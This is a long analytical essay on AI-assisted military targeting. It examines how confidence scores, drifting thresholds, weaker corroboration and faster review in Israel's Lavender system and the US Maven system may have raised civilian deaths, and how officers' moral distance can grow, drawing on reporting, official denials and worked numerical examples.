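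An armed force could test how a stated confidence score affects decisions by giving trained officers the same realistic target folders and randomly varying whether each folder shows no score, a score of 85 or a score of 97. Some folders would describe civilians, so that researchers could count wrongful approvals as well as total approvals. They could also record how often each officer asks for more surveillance and whether she opens the underlying records. If higher scores led officers to approve more strikes on the civilians, or to ask for less evidence about them, that would be evidence that the score itself makes wrongful killing more likely.

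## How the required certainty shifts over time: Lavender in Gaza

Researchers can keep the rules fixed while they measure how officers respond to a score, but in a war the rules may change from week to week, and officers' habits may change with them. Threshold drift is a change over time in the certainty actually required before a strike, whether or not anyone ordered the change. The most detailed public evidence of it comes from Israeli intelligence officers who described how they used a program called Lavender in Gaza.

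### Four changes that look alike from outside

Suppose an army strikes 50 suspected fighters a day one month and 100 a day the next, and a larger share of the people it targets are civilians. An outside observer can't tell from those figures alone why they changed.

The army may have lowered the threshold, for example from 90 to 80. The model and everyone's scores would then be unchanged, but officers would see names that the software used to hide.

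It may instead have widened the category. If "fighter" comes to include anyone who works for the armed group's civilian government, a tax clerk can score 95 without any change in the threshold. The score may even be correct, since the clerk belongs to the wider category.

Another possibility is that the army stopped requiring corroboration. An officer who used to need a high score and two reports from informants may now need only the score.

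The reviewer's standard may instead have loosened while the written rules stayed the same. She approves a file she would have sent back a month earlier, perhaps without noticing the change.

Different records would reveal each change:

| Change | What stays the same | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model, the category and the checks | A dated log of the threshold |
| Wider category | The threshold and the checks | Old versions of the definition and the training labels |
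| Less corroboration | The threshold and the category | The evidence in each target folder |
| Sliding personal standard | Every written rule | The officer's decisions on old files that she reviews again |

The Israeli military has published none of these records for Lavender, so the evidence consists of testimony, almost all of it anonymous.

### What officers say Lavender does

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said Lavender draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. People who share enough characteristics with those members get a high rating.

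The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people for a December 2024 investigation, also described a score for the likelihood of membership. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed address and phone number, or were mentioned in Hamas files. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar system. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions.

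Lavender lists people, while a related system called the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. According to The Washington Post, the Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms, and a recommendation enters the military's "target bank" after an analyst vets it and a senior officer approves it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

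Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, about 1.6% of Gaza's population, and that the army approved Lavender's lists for general use about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender had marked 90% of them correctly. The reported 10% error rate comes from this check. It gives the figure an officer needs, the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, because the sample was drawn from people Lavender had selected.

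If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 13% because of chance alone. The staff's definition of a correct identification is a bigger problem. Abraham writes that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. If they counted ministry clerks as correct identifications, more than 10% of the people on the list were outside the armed wing.

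*'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), published in the Guardian, reports the same six officers' testimony, so it is not independent confirmation. The Washington Post did its own interviews, but some of its anonymous sources could be the same people. Much of the most specific testimony comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B.

The officers also disagree about dates. One said that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only for the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came after two weeks. Another said that the tracking lists grew a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, to include everyone Lavender had marked. These conflicts make it hard to put the changes in order, though they don't discredit the officers.

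### A lower threshold

B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets. He gave no figures, and he is the main source for the claim.

The effect of such a change is easy to underestimate. Here is an invented example with calibrated scores:

| Threshold | People added to the list | Their average score | Civilians among those added | Civilians in the whole list |
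|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 96 | 400 (4%) | 4% |
| 80 | 5,000 more | 85 | 750 (15%) | 8% |
| 70 | 6,000 more | 75 | 1,500 (25%) | 13% |

People scored between 80 and 90 are wrong targets 10% to 20% of the time, whatever the average for the whole list. After the threshold falls to 80, a commander could truthfully report that 92% of the people on the list are fighters, even though only 85% of the newly added people are.

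The share of civilians among one day's targets can be higher than the average. B. said that his team went through its targets very quickly. If an army first strikes everyone scored above 90 and then lowers the threshold to 80, all of the next day's targets will have scores between 80 and 90, and about 15% of them would be civilians.

Certainty can also fall while the threshold stays the same. War forces civilians to move house and change phones, and both raise a person's score. One of Abraham's sources said Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. Unless engineers recalibrated the model after October 2023, a score of 90 may have been weaker evidence in November than in the summer.

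### A wider category

B. also said the number of people marked "changed all the time" because it depended on how the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, Lavender listed civil defence workers and police officers. He said these people helped the Hamas government but "don't really endanger soldiers". International law normally treats both groups as civilians.

Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the examples of "operatives" include civil defence workers, the model will also give high scores to other people whose calls and movements resemble theirs, many of them ordinary civilians.

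An error rate measured before such a change no longer applies afterwards. Suppose staff check a list of 20,000 people and find that 18,000 belong to the armed wing, so the error rate is 10%. The army then widens the category to include police and civil defence, which adds 10,000 people. Of these, 9,000 are police officers or rescue workers and 1,000 are listed by mistake. By the new definition, 27,000 of the 30,000 people are correctly listed, so the error rate is still 10%. But only 18,000 of the 30,000, or 60%, belong to the armed wing.

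The estimate that Lavender wrongly marked 10% of people comes from a sample that staff checked about two weeks into the war. The list peaked at 37,000 people, and it may have reached that size under a different definition or a lower threshold. The number of civilians on it could therefore have been much higher than 3,700, which is 10% of the peak.

### Less corroboration

The evidence that the military began requiring less corroboration is stronger, because two investigations describe the change. Before the war, analysts had to confirm entries in the target bank with at least two independent sources, according to The Washington Post. For Lavender, the rule was two pieces of intelligence from humans. Two people told the newspaper that the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating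 Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the target only had to be male, which agrees with what the officers Abraham interviewed said about junior suspects.

Suppose 90% of the people on a list are fighters, and each piece of human intelligence confirms 80% of the fighters but only 10% of the civilians. If the errors are independent, the number of civilians among every 10,000 approved targets would be:

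| Human intelligence required | Civilians per 10,000 approved targets |
|---|---|
| Two pieces | 17 |
| One piece | 137 |
| None | 1,000 |

Each cut multiplies the errors by seven or eight, but dropping the last piece adds by far the most errors. One of the newspaper's sources similarly thought that halving the work was acceptable in war and that the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work".

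Checking that the target is male adds little. If 20 of the 100 civilians on a list of 1,000 are women, the check removes them and leaves 80 civilian men among 980 names, so the share of civilians falls from 10% to about 8%. The check also could not catch the cases that B. said made up most of Lavender's mistakes, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

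Some soldiers had another check, which compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches appeared to be accurate. But a match shows only that the man in the house is the man in the database, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed he was still an active member.

### A sliding personal standard

Officers' own standards may have slipped too. B. said that his colleagues checked the machine's answers at first, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system" and looked only at whether the target was a man. He explained that Lavender had been right most of the time. It is hard to tell whether the short check was a habit or a rule, because he also described it as the protocol.

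Because the number of attacks had fallen, another officer added about 1,200 people to Where's Daddy?, a tracking system that alerted officers when a suspect entered his home. He told Abraham that he did this "totally of my own accord" and that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision. The standard for confirming that a target was at home also varied. An officer said that people sometimes double-checked and sometimes accepted that the man had been there in the last few hours. In one case, staff located the target at home at 8 p.m., but by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he and his family had moved elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building.

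B. said that Lavender had "proven itself", but he and his colleagues had little chance to find out if it was unreliable. According to Abraham's sources, the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects, to save time. B. and his colleagues therefore based their trust on the initial sample and on whatever they had noticed before the checks stopped.

Laboratory research shows that people's standards can shift without their noticing. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers told them to be consistent and offered them money for it. People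 also began to judge more faces as threatening and more research proposals as unethical when clear examples of each became rarer.

Something similar could happen to an officer whose army strikes the clearest cases first. As obvious fighters become rare in her files, she may start to see ambiguous men as fighters. The effect could also make her more cautious. If she thinks of her job as finding civilians listed by mistake, and there are few of them, she may start to see civilians in files she would once have approved.

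The study's conditions were very different from war. Participants judged dots, faces and proposals with no machine advising them and no superior demanding more blue dots. The study also can't explain approvals that depended only on whether a voice was male, because that check leaves almost no room for an officer's standard to change. It is more relevant to officers who read the whole file.

### Review times and limits on civilian deaths

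B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Both accounts may be accurate, because B. was describing the check that a junior suspect was male, and he said that a strike still needed a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. The Post's range covers recommendations from both systems, including buildings, and an analyst may need hours to investigate a suspected tunnel. Neither account includes an average, so we can't tell how many targets received 20 seconds and how many received five hours.

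The reported limits on civilian deaths also changed over time. Two of Abraham's officers said the army allowed each strike on a junior suspect to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and rose again. The officers said that when the target was a senior commander, the army several times approved strikes it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

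Other reporting supports these figures. In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. He and his New York Times colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Country News, summarising their investigation, adds that the military removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. A former Israeli military lawyer told The Washington Post that the accepted figure in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level target. An American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero civilians.

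A limit works only if officers compare it with an accurate estimate. The officers Abraham interviewed said that software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had supposedly left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. With a limit of five, officers could have approved a strike on that house while all ten were inside. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

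### The Israeli military's denials

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the IDF's own additional restrictions.

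On civilian deaths, the IDF said that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected harm for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields. It said that members of an armed group's military wing are lawful targets and that its legal policy on this did not change during the war. The Guardian's version of the statement, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens by calling some claims "baseless in fact" and others the product of a flawed understanding of military directives and law.

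The military told Abraham that its AI programs were "auxiliary tools" and denied that a kill list existed. A few days later, according to UPI (2024), a spokesman defended Lavender as a way to collect and analyse information before operations. The military told The Washington Post that an officer must approve every recommendation and that the tools had, if anything, made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The Forward reports that the military admitted to the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October, but said it had always followed the law.

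The dispute continued in 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor based the film on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, which they describe in *'NAZA'* (2026). They had already published some of the testimony as news reports, so the film is only partly new evidence. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. i24NEWS (2026), in *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch*, reports that the military rejected the film's claims when the Guardian put it online on 7 December.

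Some of the denials are compatible with the testimony, since a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure skip. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) also points out that the military doesn't seem to deny producing targets on a large scale with digital tools. But the claim that the IDF has no system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture about ranking people and setting a threshold, or with the three people who described Lavender's scores to The Washington Post. Lavender therefore probably produces membership scores. How officers used those scores is less certain, and Sylvia argued in his article for RUSI that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

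### Policy or drift

These changes may have been deliberate policy rather than drift. Commanders may have decided to kill many more people, accepted less certainty and more civilian deaths to do so, and used the scores to carry out that policy.

The order of events supports this explanation. Within hours of the Hamas attack, the army allowed officers to endanger up to 20 people per strike, about two weeks before it reportedly approved Lavender's lists for general use. According to an Israeli newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, the chief of staff told a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly told him to bring down buildings anyway.

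The army also decided after 7 October that it could bomb any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, regardless of rank. In earlier wars, it had bombed only senior commanders at home, and officers investigated each one at length. The new policy required tens of thousands of names, and Abraham's sources said this was why the army turned to automation. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch, speaking to +972 Magazine, attributed the way the military used these systems to "human decisions".

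The reported limit for junior suspects also fell to five before it rose again. The officers said the army later stopped mass strikes on such people, partly because of American pressure and partly to save bombs. Orders would explain these reversals, but a gradual decline in officers' standards would not.

Even so, the software affected what commanders could do. B. said that the army didn't know who the junior operatives were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Without Lavender, commanders could still have bombed Gaza heavily, but they could not have attacked tens of thousands of named people in their homes. The score also gave officers under pressure a quick way to meet a demand for more targets. They could get more names in a day by lowering the required score, whereas finding more names under the old process took more investigation.

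Policy also doesn't explain everything the officers described. The man who added 1,200 people to the tracking system did so without being ordered to, and some senior leaders may not have known how weak the evidence had become. According to The Washington Post, an analyst could look up the information behind a prediction, but intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said, and he was not sure that the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. A commander who demanded more targets could therefore have been unable to tell names that two informants had confirmed from names based only on a score.

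## Speed and number of targets: the American Maven system

Lavender gave Israeli officers more names than they could investigate properly. American forces could face the same problem with Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects that analysts had missed. Unlike Lavender, Maven mainly finds things such as vehicles and does not rate people. A human still approves each strike. But the Pentagon values Maven largely for its speed, and faster detection can leave less time to check each target.

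### What Maven detects and what an operator sees

Maven refers to two kinds of software. One is a set of computer-vision models that label people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images. The other is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that shows those labels on a map along with other intelligence. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

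A detection appears as a yellow box around an object in the live picture. Without changing programs, the operator can check the label, choose the object as a target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a step before the order, in which the software helps pass the request up the chain of command for approval. The system also includes large language models, which speed up the steps around a strike but do not find the targets, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

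Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* is a detailed history of the system. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first models assessed each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off and distracted the operators. A confidence threshold may explain the flicker. If the threshold is 0.50 and a truck scores 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 in three successive frames, its box appears, vanishes and reappears. The designers also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering him with a blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder.

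Neither CSIS's description of the screen nor Manson's interviews about it mention a confidence score or a cutoff. Some rule must determine when a box appears, but these accounts don't explain what the rule is, who can change it or whether operators can see the score for a box. If operators can't see the score, a truck that scored 0.51 and a truck that scored 0.99 get identical boxes.

### Reported accuracy

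An early model was about 80% accurate at identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in December 2017, according to a report relayed in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Manson's book gives a much less favorable account of the early years. In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) writes that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Intercept, the book reports accuracy below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%.

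Some of the conflict may come from different meanings of "accuracy". Suppose 100 vehicles pass a camera, and the model draws boxes around 80 of them and also around 120 rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its boxes are wrong.

Bloomberg reported in 2024, according to Nordot, that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and 30% in snow. If the only choice were "tank" or "not a tank" and their errors were independent, Maven would be right in about 22% of its disagreements with those soldiers, so they should usually keep their own answers. Maven is more useful for finding things that nobody has noticed. In one live raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, which helped win over sceptics.

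Engineers have kept changing the models. Early in the war in Ukraine, they retrained the models overnight to handle tanks and snow, and Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that the weather was making an algorithm perform worse and got the developers to improve it. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new accuracy figure, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of the system that American forces used in 2026.

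### When targets arrive faster than people can check them

In 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine find Russian forces. Kraus writes that the corps sent Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System.

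If each of 1,000 targets a day gets a 30-minute review by one person, the reviews take 500 hours, so about 21 people have to be reviewing around the clock. At one minute per target, one person at a time is enough.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target | Hours of review | People reviewing at every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 150 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 500 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 83 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 17 | 1 |

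Staffing 21 posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts requires 63 people. More are needed if a lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm must each also spend half an hour on every target.

According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. US Army leaders now want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, a staff of 20 could spend an average of 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision, compared with two hours for a staff of 2,000.

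If 21 reviewers can check about 1,000 targets a day but the software proposes 1,500, the backlog grows by about 500 a day. The delay may be tolerable for buildings, but a mobile missile launcher will probably have left by the time anyone reviews it. The commander could find more reviewers, raise the threshold so that the software proposes fewer targets, give up some targets, or cut each review from 30 minutes to 20. Shortening reviews is the easiest choice because it needs no extra staff, gives up no targets and may not require a change to any written rule. In Gaza, an officer reported much shorter reviews, of about 20 seconds each.

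Shorter reviews can make errors grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose 10% of proposed targets are wrong, and a 30-minute review catches 80% of the mistakes while a one-minute review catches 20%. An army that reviews 100 targets a day for 30 minutes each will approve two wrong ones. If it reviews 1,000 a day for one minute each, it will approve 80 wrong ones, or 40 times as many mistakes for ten times as many targets.

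One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." As with the experiments on deference, his agreement can't show automation bias unless we know how often the algorithm was right. He may also have been confirming labels rather than ordering strikes, though people later in the process may rely on those labels. From her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points in the decision process where humans had been involved. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

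The first-day figure from Iran doesn't show how long Americans spent on each target, because planners can prepare fixed targets months in advance. The pace also slowed later. Manson put the total at more than 12,000 targets by early April, an average of roughly 300 a day. If seven reviewers were on duty at all times, one of them could spend half an hour on each target.

Central Command has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds. That speedup could be harmless if the process is collecting satellite images, but alarming if it is deciding whether a building is a school. Manson argues that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026,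 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, looked at what happened to civilians in Somalia after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The investigation compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes for the two years before that date and the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

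| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike, but with numbers this small, chance alone could explain the change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5.

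The figures don't show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the "near certainty" standard that had applied to strikes there and let lower-ranking commanders approve them. The military also used private contractors more. Looser rules would probably produce more strikes, and more deaths per strike, even without new software.

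The operators in Somalia also had Maven disconnected for part of the "after" period, so it can't have affected strikes during that time. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes AI's role nearly impossible to establish, according to the investigation itself.

The death counts are uncertain too. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars rates a report "fair" if at least two credible sources claim civilian harm and military action in the area was likely or confirmed. At that time, Airwars counted at least 71 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007 from fair or confirmed reports, while the US military admitted two. A later Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 on the same basis. The minimums in the 2026 investigation add up to 104 for only four years, so the investigation must include weaker reports or deaths that Airwars added later. The Bureau of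 Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the collector changed midway through the "after" period.

The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to people who claim that it did, but the same gaps in the records could hide a benefit. If the looser rules alone would have led to 100 deaths, for instance, Maven would have prevented 21 of them. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

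### The Barisha strike

One strike in Syria gives more direct evidence of how a detection can lead to a death. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

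Shabibi believes the vehicle was carrying Barakat, a farm labourer whose friends were driving him home from work at an olive press about 300 metres from the raid. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by the strike and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is correct, Maven made no mistake, because there was a vehicle where it detected one. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.99 would have given the commander no information about who was inside. Improving the model's accuracy would not have prevented this kind of error, and could make it more common, because the model would detect more vehicles whose occupants nobody has identified.

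Maven may have made a difference in this case, since the observers had not seen the vehicle themselves. The account doesn't establish whether the commander saw a score, how long he had to decide or what other information he had. With troops nearby, he may have thought waiting was dangerous.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including more than 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built sometime between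 2013 and 2016.

That history makes outdated intelligence a plausible explanation. If planners listed the whole compound as a target before the wall went up and nobody updated the entry, the school would have stayed on the list as part of a naval base. The images fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show what the planners' records contained.

AI's role in the strike on the school is conjecture. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, and American forces were using Maven in the campaign. Neither fact shows that Maven proposed the school as a target, that an officer relied on Maven when approving the strike, or that a confidence score was involved.

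If an old entry was the cause, haste on the first day of the war is only part of the explanation, because the wall had been visible for about ten years. Rechecking a list takes far less labour than reviewing targets during a battle. Checking 10,000 fixed targets for half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Software that compares old and new images could make this faster, but a model that learned from the old entry could give the school a high score for being part of the base.

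### More lawful targets

Faster targeting could lead to many more civilian deaths even if every target were correct. In an article with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Shereshevsky argues that this speed threatens what they call the principle of restraint. The laws of war don't require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have always left many alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. As software removes the limits on capacity, armies can come much closer to causing the most destruction the law allows.

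Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike was proportionate and killed one bystander on average, annual civilian deaths would rise from 100 to 18,250 without any unlawful attacks. The rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so it doesn't limit total civilian deaths.

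He and Shany consider, as one remedy, presuming that a strike is illegal if software helped select the target and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that stricter limits might encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

The decision formula from the discussion of law supports part of this argument. If an army strikes the most important targets first, later targets are worth less, so officers should demand more certainty before attacking them. Reviewers working through a long list should therefore check each target more thoroughly towards the end, when they may have the least time.

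The argument holds only if limited capacity was what restrained armies. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. More strikes can also be good, as when Ukraine uses American help to hit an invading army's vehicles. His concern applies mainly to wars in which hostility leaves armies with little moral or practical reason to hold back.

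Supporters of Maven reply that it gives analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the project in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. An American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and one member of the Maven team argued that they would have lived if the military had adopted AI for its drone video sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but software that detects a child in a courtyard could save lives.

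By Cukor's percentages, the reply fails once each analyst handles more than about 33 times as many targets. An analyst who spent ten hours on a target would have spent 18 minutes of them on analysis. If software did all the collecting, she could spend an hour analysing each of ten targets in the same time. With 33 targets she would be back to about 18 minutes each, and with 100 she would have six. CSIS's tenfold increase would give her more time to analyse each target than before, provided the number of analysts stayed the same. But if an army also cut the staff from 2,000 to 20, each analyst would have less time per target than she had before the software.

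Collecting data can also be a way of checking it. An analyst who gathers the evidence herself may notice that the phone records are six months old or that two reports came from the same informant. If software collects everything for her, she will have more time to look for such problems, but she can only spot them if the screen shows the source and date of each piece of evidence.

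## Moral distance and the sense of responsibility

An officer with plenty of time and good evidence may still feel moral distance, a weakened sense of personally killing a particular human being. She may feel that the software chose the target and she only gave formal approval, or she may accept that the decision is hers but hardly think of the target as a person.

### Miles, hatred and legal blame

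Moral distance often grows with physical distance. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reports many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand fighting and virtually none at long range. But an officer one mile from a man's house who sees only his name and a confidence score may be more morally distant from him than a drone pilot who has watched him for days from thousands of miles away.

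Dehumanisation means treating people as less than human. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes an animalistic form, which works through contempt and disgust, and a mechanistic form, which reduces people to objects or data and works through "cold indifference". The mechanistic form overlaps with moral distance, but dehumanising a target is different from feeling less responsible for the killing. An officer can accept that the target is a man with a family and still feel that the system picked him, while a soldier who thinks of his enemies as vermin may still feel that he is personally killing them.

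An officer who feels nothing when she approves an unlawful strike is no less legally liable for it. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that autonomous weapons simply execute rules that humans have programmed and do not decide anything. If he is right, people remain responsible, though they may not feel responsible.

Moral distance also differs from moral deskilling, a gradual loss of the ability to make ethical judgments. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI may lose practical wisdom even if the AI makes better decisions than they would. Deskilling would take months or years, whereas an officer could feel distant from even the first strike she approves.

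### How a score might create distance

One proposed cause of moral distance is that the officer sees the target as a score. Renic and Schwarz argue that AI identifies people through statistical patterns that may have little to do with who they are or what they intend. They quote an American intelligence source on the special operations troops who hunted people with drones. He said that a target became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier such as a phone number, and that staff eventually stopped using the person's name. He thought this dehumanised people before anyone asked whether killing them was legitimate. His account supports the idea that labels matter, but the effect he described did not require a confidence score, since a phone number was enough.

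A score can also make approving a strike look like applying a rule. If the threshold is 90 and a man scores 93, the officer may feel that the decision has already been made. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued in 1973 that "authorization", "routinization" and dehumanisation weaken people's restraints against violence. Authorization means that an authority has approved the killing, so people stop consulting their own consciences. Routinization leaves them fewer decisions to make and turns their attention to the details of the job. Renic and Schwarz add that a machine can acquire a kind of authority because it seems neutral and superior to human judgment.

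Cummings gives the medical example of APACHE, a hospital scoring system that helps determine when further treatment would be futile. It predicts outcomes well for groups of patients but less well for individuals, and its designers recommended using it only for consultation. She worries that overworked staff could come to treat its recommendation as the default and feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. APACHE is the closest parallel in her article to a confidence score on a target, but she raises this reaction only as a possibility and doesn't report any doctors who reacted this way.

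The officer may then feel that any blame lies with the system. Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface or procedure that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. In her view, it can make it easier to slip into what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls moral disengagement, in which people switch off the self-condemnation that normally stops them from doing wrong. They may tell themselves, for example, that an authority is responsible or that everyone in a large group shares the blame. Cummings suggests that people may come to see the computer as another member of the group, and cites interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

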